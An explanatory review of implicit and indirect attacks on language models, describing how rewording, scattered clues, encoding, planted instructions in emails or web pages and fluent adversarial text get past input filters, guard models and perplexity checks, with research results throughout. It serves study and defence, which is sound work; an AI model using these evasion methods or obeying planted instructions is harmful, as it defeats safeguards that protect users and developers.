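# Implicit and indirect attacks on language models, and the automated attackers that adapt them to each target

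## How do language models refuse harmful requests, and what is a jailbreak?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer these models to the public as assistants that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act for users by browsing the web or sending email. The companies want the assistants to help with almost everything but refuse a small range of requests, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks state the harmful request openly and give a pretext for it. Implicit jailbreaks leave the request unstated but convey it through what the words imply or mean in combination. People write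 many jailbreaks by hand, but language models can also write them and revise each attempt based on the target model's replies.

Jailbreaks are possible partly because of how a model takes in text. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any document the model has to work on all arrive as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) points out that a model has only the text itself to tell instructions from material it is meant to work on. Developers do label the parts and train the model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above a web page, but this learned ranking can fail.

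In a harmless example, a host sets up an assistant to answer questions about a surprise party and writes in the system prompt that it must keep the venue secret. When a user asks where the party is, the assistant says it can't share the venue and offers to help with the dress code instead. The user could then seek the venue indirectly, by asking questions whose answers look innocent but narrow it down.

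### What a request passes through

The party assistant's only safeguard is an instruction. Commercial models have several safeguards, and Anthropic lists its own as access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. None of these is reliable on its own, but Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that together they make misuse very difficult. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth.

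Some of what a user experiences as refusal comes from software around the model, so the same model can answer a question in one product and appear to refuse it in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted people and organisations. The successors that Anthropic released in November, described in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep this arrangement.

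The input filter is part of that software. A safety filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. Fortune (2025) likens such classifiers to extra security gates in front of the main model. An input filter reads the user's message, and sometimes the conversation before it, before the model has written an answer. It cannot check who the user is or what they will do next. Anthropic compensates for these limits by setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin.

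Using a filter to control whether the other defences switch on is risky. Bayoumi and colleagues built a system that hardened only the prompts a classifier flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on the system. The researchers then removed the filter and hardened every request, accepting the downsides for harmless requests.

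Next, the model itself can refuse. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on harmful and harmless requests and reinforces the safe responses, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. The model can use much more information than a filter that checks one message at a time, including the system prompt, the whole conversation, documents and tool results. That matters in the self-harm and violence conversations described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where typically no single message reveals a harmful intent but the conversation can. However, the model has no information about the user's other conversations unless the operator passes along signals from them, as OpenAI does in some cases. It is also exposed to attack in a way that a separate filter need not be, because the attacker writes directly into the text that shapes its answer. Training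 is limited too, because collections of known attacks are small, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them while staying vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the answer while the model is generating it. Classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numerical states inside the network, and if these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user. A separate check then assesses whether the content is harmful, and the answer either resumes or ends there. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

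An output filter checks what the model has written, so it doesn't have to predict what an odd prompt will produce. OpenAI scans conversations in two steps: a fast classifier picks out those that touch on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks, and a slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In the version that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, the model rereads its own answer in a fresh context that leaves out the user's prompt, so the prompt can't directly influence the review. When added to hardened prompts, this check cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, from 18.3% to 9.7%. But a reviewer that can't see the conversation may miss what a bland answer reveals to the user. If the party assistant gives away the venue by recommending a particular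 tram stop, the reviewer may not notice, because the reply doesn't contain the venue's name.

The last layer, account monitoring, looks for patterns over time, which the other layers mostly miss. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful whole. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict or ban the account or, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, switch it to a version of the model's behaviour that refuses more. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. Much of this review and enforcement happens after the model's answer has gone out. It also depends on telling users apart. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of its end users, and without one it is harder to single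 out the customer who is causing trouble.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak contributed to the suspension of two commercial models in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

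Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it does show that whether an input is a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards withhold, not on how much harm the input does. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks behaviour within the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. As of that post, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

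Researchers draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections in different places. For Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the difference is whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer; in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Wallace and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the system prompt, and keep "jailbreak" for attempts to get forbidden content. Bayoumi and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the direct form of prompt injection. A guest who talks the party assistant into naming the venue has done both things at once, because here the host's instruction is the safeguard and the venue is the forbidden content. (Real system prompts are often less sensitive. Anthropic publishes its own and makes no attempt to stop Claude from revealing them.)

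Indirect prompt injection is easier to distinguish from a jailbreak because the user has done nothing wrong. Someone else hides instructions in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, that an AI agent reads while working. If the party assistant also handled the host's mail, a message from the florist might contain an instruction to send the address to every guest.

### Who attacks, and who keeps score

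Developers try to find jailbreaks before anyone else does through red teaming, which means attacking a system in its owner's interest to find and fix failures. People, software or both can carry out the attacks. In an automated test, the target model is the language model under attack, together with its filters if the test includes them; some papers call it the defender or the victim. An attacker model is a language model that writes the attacks. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether a reply is the harmful result the attack was meant to produce. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiments, the judge counts a success only when the reply is itself an instance of the forbidden behaviour, not when it discusses the behaviour or argues against it.

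The attack success rate can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals that the attacker reached at least once within some number of tries. The two can differ widely. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but more attempts still raise the chance of at least one success.

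Results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, though some black-box tests also supply the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Ordinary users of a commercial model have black-box access. White-box access includes the weights and everything computed from them. Publishing a filter's weights, as OpenAI did with a set of safety classifiers in 2025, gives everyone white-box access to that filter. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Fortune that this can help attackers as well as defenders. Red teams often have a level of access between the two. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, and its outside testers learned at which stage a request was blocked.

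### Why a defence has to face an attacker who adapts

A fixed attack stays the same each time it is used, whatever the target replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack based on the target's replies or on what they know about the defence. Much of the published evidence for defences comes from fixed attacks, because a list of old jailbreaks is easy to run and gives everyone the same test.

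Security researchers have long distrusted tests that use only known attacks. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that one should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defender has to commit to a design, which the attacker can then study before choosing an attack that works. A defence built with old attacks in mind will probably stop them, so passing a test against them is little evidence that it will stop a new one.

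Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the text with delimiters to keep the model on the user's task, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

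A smaller comparison by Bayoumi and colleagues, on two open models from 2024, shows where some of the gap comes from. Their attacker model had up to ten attempts at each of the 300 HarmBench requests. The self-reminder in the table is a note after the user's message that restates the model's safety obligations. The layered defence combines that note with spotlighting and the output check.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
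|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed test shows no clear difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting. If anything, it favours spotlighting, which is about twice as easy to defeat. Fixed tests can therefore mislead people about which defence to choose, as well as how much protection it gives.

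Most of the rise, however, seems to come from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the researchers hid the replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. It still got past the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. With a sample this small, the difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance. The attacker was also a weak 7-billion-parameter model that may be bad at learning from what it reads, so the result may not apply to stronger attackers.

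Researchers and companies differ in emphasis about what a defence is for. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, and they don't consider it secure if a few days of processor time can break it. The companies have a more modest aim. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type; both try to make jailbreaks difficult to find. That is a reasonable aim for a product with account monitoring, where every failed attempt could also get the attacker caught. But only an attacker who keeps trying can show how difficult that is. OpenAI's tests of Astra without its filters include both a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models and conversations in which the attacker adjusts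 its strategy as it goes. In the second test, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

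## What makes an attack implicit or indirect?

Whether an attack is veiled doesn't determine whether the attacker adapts. A guest who wants the address of the surprise party can ask for it openly twenty times, changing the pretext after each refusal, or ask one veiled question and give up if it fails. Researchers call veiled attacks "implicit" or "indirect", but they use both words for several kinds of attack, and a success rate for one kind is poor evidence about the others.

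An attack is implicit if its text, read on its own, doesn't openly state the harmful request, and explicit if it does. This is the simplest test, and much of what researchers call implicit fits it, but some doesn't.

### From implied insults to implied requests

Before jailbreaks existed, people who built software to find abuse on social media already knew that a message can do harm without offensive words. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) classified abusive messages by whether they attack a particular person or a whole group, and by whether the abuse is explicit or implicit. They likened the second distinction to the one linguists draw between denotation, the literal meaning of a word, and connotation, its social associations. One of their examples of implicit abuse is a compliment on somebody's intelligence, which reads as praise unless the reader knows that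 it was a reply to a beauty contestant's poor answer.

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or circumlocution, that disparages a protected group or spreads prejudice about it. They built a test set by collecting tweets from American hate groups, removing the openly offensive ones and asking people to label the rest. Even people found this hard, and all three labellers agreed on only 46% of the tweets.

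Two existing tools trained on explicit hate did badly at telling the implied hate from harmless tweets, scoring 44 and 55 on F1. F1 is out of 100 and combines the share of hateful tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. A model trained on the implicit tweets scored 70. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool that scored 44, because the researchers had used it to remove offensive tweets, so those that remained were the kind it tends to miss. The other tool, Google's Perspective API, did not have this disadvantage.

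Of 100 hateful tweets that the best model missed, 15 used coded symbols and 19 depended on a relation between statements that look harmless separately. Attackers use both methods to jailbreak language models, by encoding requests or splitting them into parts.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, then showed that a language model can write such text itself. They had GPT-3.5 reply to provocative remarks with implied insults, and human annotators decided which replies were toxic. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each of five classifiers labeled harmless. Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation are public services. The researchers trained two others, one on TOXIGEN, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and one on BAD, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. Davinci-003 is an older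 OpenAI language model, which they prompted to act as a classifier.

| Toxic text | Perspective | Moderation | TOXIGEN | BAD | Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | 14% | 73% | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| Implied hate in tweets | 73% | 75% | 42% | 16% | 11% |
| Implied insults by GPT-3.5 | 97% | 97% | 75% | 64% | 58% |
| Implied insults by a model trained to evade | 100% | 98% | 83% | 90% | 63% |

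The effect of implication is clearest in Perspective's results. Moderation, by contrast, missed almost as many openly offensive tweets as veiled ones, so something other than implication must explain most of its failures on the tweets.

For the last row, Wen and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaMA-13B, with rewards for implied insults and for getting past the BAD classifier. This training raised the classifier's miss rate from 64% to 90%. The other four classifiers also did worse, although the model had not been trained against them. The trained model was already an automated attacker that adapted implicit text to a defence.

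In the same study, a new classifier trained partly on 4,000 labelled replies of this kind caught 82% of GPT-3.5's implied insults, while Davinci-003 caught 42%. This gives some reason for optimism, because a classifier can evidently learn a style of implication it has seen. But the test replies came from the same models as the training replies, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar style.

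The parallel with jailbreaks is limited because an implied insult does harm as soon as somebody reads it, while an implied request does harm only once the target model has understood and answered it. That answer may be explicit. If a guest uses a veiled question to get the party assistant to name the venue, the name still appears in the reply, where an output filter can find it.

### What jailbreak researchers call implicit

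A survey of safety filters by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, has a formal definition of a jailbreak that helps to show where the implicit kind fits in. Let *P* be the prompt, *R* the reply and *G* the harmful goal. Against a filter that inspects the prompt, the attack succeeds if

Assess(*P*) = allow and Judge(*R*, *G*) = True.

The prompt *P* has to get past the filter and the reply has to fulfil the goal *G*, but *P* need not mention *G*. Wang and colleagues' category of implicit jailbreaks covers many ways of hiding the goal. An attacker can swap words in the request, split it into smaller ones, give clues to it, translate it into a language in which the model's safety training is weak, or encode it.

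Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, adopted this scheme to build a test for jailbreak judges. The scheme's five categories are manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. They define implicit jailbreaks as those that conceal malicious intent within benign-looking queries by linguistic means, encoding or obfuscation. Four of the eleven attack methods they reproduced are implicit. One builds stories within stories, another hides the request in an innocuous prompt and has the model reassemble it, and two turn the request into a programming task.

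The categories overlap because each is based on a different criterion. "Generation-based" describes what wrote the attack, "implicit" describes how it looks, and "multi-turn" describes how long the conversation lasts. If a language model writes a disguised request and spreads it over several messages, all three labels fit. *JailMeter* lists rewording requests into the past tense as generation-based because a model does the rewording. It lists a method that splits a question into harmless fragments across a conversation as multi-turn, although the fragments hide the request at least as well as a story does.

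The category also mixes hidden requests with requests that are never stated. Suppose a guest asks the party assistant for the venue in a simple cipher. The prompt contains the whole request, and a filter that can decode it can treat it like any other open request. If the guest instead asks for a story in which a host tells a friend where tonight's party is, the prompt still asks for the location, with a pretext, so a reader would call it explicit. In *Play Guessing Game with LLM*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) make this objection to scenario-based jailbreaks in general, arguing that the malicious intent stays visible whatever the invented setting and that newer models recognise it.

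*Rewrite to Jailbreak* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) uses a much narrower meaning. It avoids added scenarios and strings of odd tokens, because both leave patterns that a defender can look for. Instead, it rewords the request, much as people rephrase a question after a chatbot has wrongly refused it. An attacker model learns from the target's replies which rewordings work. In the party example, a guest might ask which address to give the taxi driver. The question doesn't mention the party or a secret, so only someone who knows the host's instruction can see that it asks for the one thing the assistant must not reveal. Some of the paper's rewordings are less subtle and still name the forbidden subject, but sound less like requests for instructions.

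The broad and narrow meanings of "implicit" hardly overlap. *JailMeter* treats nested fiction as a standard implicit jailbreak, while *Rewrite to Jailbreak* treats invented scenarios as the obvious kind of attack that its method is meant to improve on. Plain rewording counts as implicit in *Rewrite to Jailbreak* but not in *JailMeter*. The two papers' success rates for "implicit" attacks therefore cover different attacks.

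Chang and colleagues' own method, Puzzler, falls in between. It gives the target model a set of clues, each too slight to reveal the goal, and leaves the model to infer the goal from all of them together. For example, a party guest might mention a river view, free parking and a stage for the band, then ask the assistant to work out which place fits and write directions to it. *SoK* and *JailMeter* classify Puzzler as implicit, but *Rewrite to Jailbreak* groups it with the scenario attacks, presumably because the clues are part of a fictional scene.

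An attack that hides its intent from a filter must still be clear enough for the target model to understand. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) states this requirement formally for requests whose harm lies in the combination of their parts. The filter's estimate that the query is malicious must stay below a threshold, while the intended task must remain identifiable from the wording. Chang and colleagues checked by hand whether jailbroken replies followed the original request, and more than 85% did on GPT-4 and other models from 2023.

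Huang and colleagues found in *JailMeter* that rewording, splitting and repeated optimisation can change a request so much that the model's willing answer no longer serves the original goal. Their test set holds 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to all eleven methods, excluding stock refusals. By their reported scores, only 73 of these replies answered the original question in full.

### When the question is innocent and the answer is dangerous

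Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreaks*, use "implicit harm" in a different sense, to mean harm from factually wrong answers to harmless inputs. They classify the risks of language models by how harmful the user's input is and how factually correct the output is, and jailbreak research deals with the harmful inputs. In one example of implicit harm, a user asks whether an umbrella would let them fly, and the model says yes and explains about lift.

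Their benchmark, JailFlipBench, consists of yes/no questions that meet three criteria:

- The question looks harmless and contains no sign of harmful intent.
- The correct answer is factual and safe.
- A wrong answer, with a plausible explanation attached, could cause real harm.

A party guest's question could meet all three. The guest asks whether the guest of honour already knows about the party. The true answer is no, and it reveals no secret. If the assistant says yes and adds that the host told her last week, the guest will probably mention the party to her.

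The researchers wrote 413 such questions on 22 topics, from nutrition to machinery. They phrased each one twice, so that the dangerous answer was "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and put both versions into eight styles, including slang, typing errors, Chinese and German, for a total of 6,608 questions. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on these questions, first asking them neutrally and then with two fixed attacks. The direct attack adds a sentence that asks for a wrong but plausible answer. The stronger "prompting attack" adds a set of rules, tells the model the right answer and orders it to assert the opposite.

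| Prompt | Lowest accuracy among ten models | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 81% | 94% |
| Direct attack | 17% | 78% |
| Prompting attack | 0% | 0.4% |

The collapse in the last row is less serious than it looks. The model has just read the right answer and an order to contradict it, so a wrong answer shows that it followed the order, not that it lacked the knowledge. The user isn't deceived either, because they asked for a falsehood. And although the question is innocent, the text of the attack is about as explicit as possible.

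The danger arises when one person writes the instruction and another reads the answer. In one of Zhou and colleagues' two threat models, an attacker alters the system prompt, and ordinary users then get confident wrong answers to ordinary questions. This scenario is serious, but the attacker must be able to change the system prompt.

Implicit harm can also occur without an attacker. Three of the models answered 95% of the plainly worded questions correctly, but only 86% when the same questions were worded in slang. Such wrong answers can hurt someone even though there is no jailbreak to detect.

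### Two meanings of "indirect"

Some researchers use "indirect" to mean "implicit". Chang and colleagues call Puzzler an "indirect jailbreak attack with implicit clues". *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) calls the axis from explicit to implicit abuse "directness". In this sense, an attack is indirect when the user makes the request themselves but in a roundabout way.

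Security researchers usually use "indirect" to describe the route by which the text reaches the model, as with the florist's message to the party assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for such attacks and demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. The attacker never needs access to the victim's conversation, and text planted on a web page can be invisible to human readers but still readable by the model.

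*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) gives a formal definition. An agent working on a user's legitimate task consults external content *X*ₑ, and the attacker controls part of that content, *M*ₐ ⊂ *X*ₑ. The attack works if *M*ₐ influences the agent's actions even though its source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent. The paper calls this an authority mismatch.

Because of this mismatch, an injection may not be recognizable from its wording alone. "Send the address to every guest" is a sensible instruction if the host gives it on the morning of the party, but an attack if it appears in a message from the florist. A filter that checks only the sentence can't tell the two cases apart, because they differ in who wrote it.

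The text of an indirect injection is therefore often explicit. The florist's message states the instruction openly, and the attack depends on nobody looking there. But an attacker can combine the two kinds of concealment. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that are encoded, hidden in an image, or split into stages, so that a short first instruction makes the model fetch a longer one.

They also describe an attack in which the attacker gets people to copy text from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instruction inside. This blurs the line between user and outsider, because the user enters the outsider's instruction. The definition depends more on who wrote the instruction and whom it works against than on who entered it.

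*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and authorities, also notes that planted text, unlike a user's own injection, can interfere with the user's instructions as well as the developer's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that text planted for agents that browse the web can suppress or falsify information, trigger unintended actions or expose sensitive material. Falsified information can cause the implicit harm that Zhou and colleagues describe. An innocent user can ask an innocent question and get a wrong answer because of instructions on a web page, without the attacker needing to change the system prompt.

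An attack can be both an indirect injection and a jailbreak. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak by its result and an injection by where the overriding instruction enters. A planted instruction that makes an agent write forbidden content is therefore both. One that makes the agent forward an email may break no content rule, in which case it is only an indirect injection.

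### The kinds side by side

Most of the confusion goes away if we describe three properties of an attack separately: where the harm is visible, who delivers the text, and whether the attacker revises it. The harm may be visible in the words themselves, in the context, in the combination of parts, or only in the consequences of the answer.

| Kind | Where the harm can be seen | Who delivers the text | Fixed or adaptive |
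|---|---|---|---|
| Open request with a pretext, including fiction that spells it out | Words | User | Either |
| Encoded request | Words, after decoding | User | Usually fixed |
| Plain rewording | Context | User | Adaptive during the search, fixed when reused |
| Scattered clues | Combination of parts | User | Fixed in Puzzler, could be adaptive |
| Innocent question with a dangerous wrong answer | Consequences of the answer | User asks; an attacker may add an instruction to answer wrongly | Either, if there is an attacker |
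| Indirect prompt injection | Words or context | Third party, through content the model reads | Either |
| Implied insult | Context | A person who posts it or a model that writes it | Either |

The rows describe typical cases, and a real attack can combine several of them. The first column of answers also depends on the reader. To train their evasive model, Wen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label toxic replies as implicit if they contained no overtly offensive words. The better classifiers could still detect some of those replies. A large language model may detect content that a keyword filter misses, and may detect it more easily if it also has the host's instructions.

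The last column is independent of the others. An implicit attack can be fixed, as when a guest discovers that the taxi question works and passes it on, word for word, to everybody else on the list. Puzzler is a published example, since it builds its clues automatically but doesn't revise the finished prompt after a refusal. An attack can also be adaptive but explicit, as when a guest claims to be the caterer, then the host's sister, then a lost delivery driver, and asks outright for the venue each time. Chang and colleagues describe PAIR, a 2023 method, in similar terms. Its attacker model keeps inventing new scenarios in response to the target's replies, but the malicious request stays visible in all of them.

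An adaptive attack isn't always stronger than a fixed one. Zhou and colleagues tested both a set of fixed rules and an attacker model that rewrote its prompt over several rounds. They counted a success only if the target gave the wrong answer with an explanation plausible enough to lead to harm. On GPT-4o, the attacker model succeeded on 86% of the plainly worded questions and the fixed rules on 66%. On the small Claude 3 Haiku, the attacker model succeeded on 33% and the fixed rules on 94%. The two attacks used different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, but it does show that adapting from a poor starting point can work much worse than reusing a good prompt.

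## Why do filters trained on openly harmful prompts miss implicit ones?

Wen and colleagues found that classifiers miss most implied insults, but their implied insults and openly offensive tweets came from different sources and differed in more than openness. A cleaner test changes only the wording of a request. Karne (2026) ran such a test in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each request had three versions: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one that softens nothing. For the party assistant, the indirect version might ask which address to give the taxi driver, and the blunt one would demand the secret venue. Language models wrote the missing versions and checked that all three asked for the same thing. Two people confirmed this on a sample, though they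 had some trouble telling direct from blunt.

Karne ran every version through four guard models, which are language models that act as safety filters. At the threshold used, each guard flagged only 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each guard flagged.

| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
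| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The target model answered more requests as the wording became less direct, so the wording most likely to get past the guards was also the most likely to get an answer. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had eight tries at each request and gave at least one answer to 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version, and between 153 and 321 of these passed unflagged, depending on the guard.

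Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original requests to check whether the softer versions were also milder, so that Gemma was right to answer them. For 297 of the 344, two separate graders both found at least one harmful answer.

Given one indirect harmful request and one ordinary message, WildGuard scores the harmful one higher 96% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 does so 70% of the time. But the scores are often too close for a threshold to catch the harmful request without also flagging many ordinary messages. Even with thresholds low enough to flag 10% of ordinary messages, the guards let through more than a third of the 344 indirect requests.

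### Filters learn what attacks usually look like

A filter learns from examples that somebody has labelled as attacks or as harmless. Training rewards it for getting the labels right, and any feature that separates the two groups will do. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *x* be a prompt, *z* its label and *φ*(*x*) a surface feature, such as the presence of a certain word. They expect a filter to rely on the feature when

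*I*(*φ*(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*).

A filter can learn to rely on a feature other than the prompt's intent if that feature is nearly as informative about the label and easier to learn. No feature can be more informative than intent when the labels are accurate, because intent then fully determines the label.

Li and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with published defences against prompt injection, then tested them for such shortcuts using only harmless prompts. In one test, each prompt contained two exam questions. With a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. The attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever comes late. Adding a single word that is common in attacks also raised refusals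 by up to 50%.

These false alarms show which features the defences respond to. An attack that lacks those features gives such a defence little to detect, although a filter can raise false alarms and still catch every attack.

Filters that check replies also use shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) shows that adding a phrase that sounds like a refusal to the start of a harmful reply could change a filter's verdict from harmful to harmless. One filter also labels whether each reply is a refusal, and that label changed in only 19% of the cases where the verdict did, so the phrase seems to have affected the harm verdict directly.

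Filters may miss implicit requests because they rely on explicit wording. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard. He computed the average change in the guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added that change while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The text stayed the same, but the flag rate rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size left it at 26%. A change computed from harmless chat messages, reworded in the same three ways, raised it to 96%. Shifting the guard's activations toward those for blunt text therefore made it flag nearly all of these requests, even when the blunt text was harmless.

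This is one intervention on one guard, and Karne treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof. A retraining experiment is also consistent with it. Qwen3Guard initially detected 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. Further training on 450 harmful requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three versions of those requests raised it to 98%. But the guard then also flagged 16% of *harmless* messages in indirect wording, up from 0.6%. Every indirect message in its training data was labeled harmful, so the guard was still relying on a surface cue, which was now the indirect wording.

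Surface cues don't explain every miss. The filter that Bayoumi and colleagues removed from their defence had let through many undisguised harmful requests.

### Tests for strange text catch only strange text

Some filters don't try to recognise harm. They test whether a prompt resembles ordinary writing, usually by its perplexity. A reference language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for a prompt *x* of *n* tokens

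PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ).

If the reference model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while a jumble of word fragments has high perplexity.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters against a kind of attack that appeared in 2023, in which a program with white-box access to a model searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model unlikely to refuse. The strings are mostly gibberish. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), perplexity filters caught every prompt the program produced and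 let through every prompt in AdvBench.

AdvBench is a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The perplexity filter was meant to catch gibberish, and these requests contained none, so it was right to pass them. Low perplexity is therefore no evidence that a request is harmless. The filter would pass a harmful request whether it was stated outright or only implied.

The same paper tried to make the gibberish more fluent by penalising high perplexity during the search. The resulting attacks almost always got past a filter that scores the whole prompt, but only 20% got past one that scores it in short windows. A stronger penalty made the attack ineffective.

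Attackers can evade a perplexity filter by writing ordinary sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, tested such a filter on instructions hidden in emails that two versions of Gemini 1.5 had to process. Set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the attacks from a search over random tokens on one version and 69% on the other. It detected none of the attacks from two methods that search for natural-language wording.

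Pratap and colleagues got the same result with 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Their perplexity test flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. They report zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records are the same 100 prompts repeated for six target models and five thresholds, so the evidence is narrower than it appears. The prompts also include role-play scenarios, which can be fluent without being implicit. Getting past the filter didn't guarantee an answer either. With no defence at all, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while the other two complied with 24 and 56.

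Defenders have also used the fact that the attacking part of a gibberish attack is a detachable string. The Erase-and-Check defence deletes the end of a prompt bit by bit and runs a safety filter on each remainder. If the prompt is a plain harmful request followed by a gibberish suffix, one of the deletions will leave just the request, which the filter can recognise. A fluent attack may have no such string to delete. Pratap and colleagues let the defence delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, and attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time at all three settings, compared with 13.3% without the defence.

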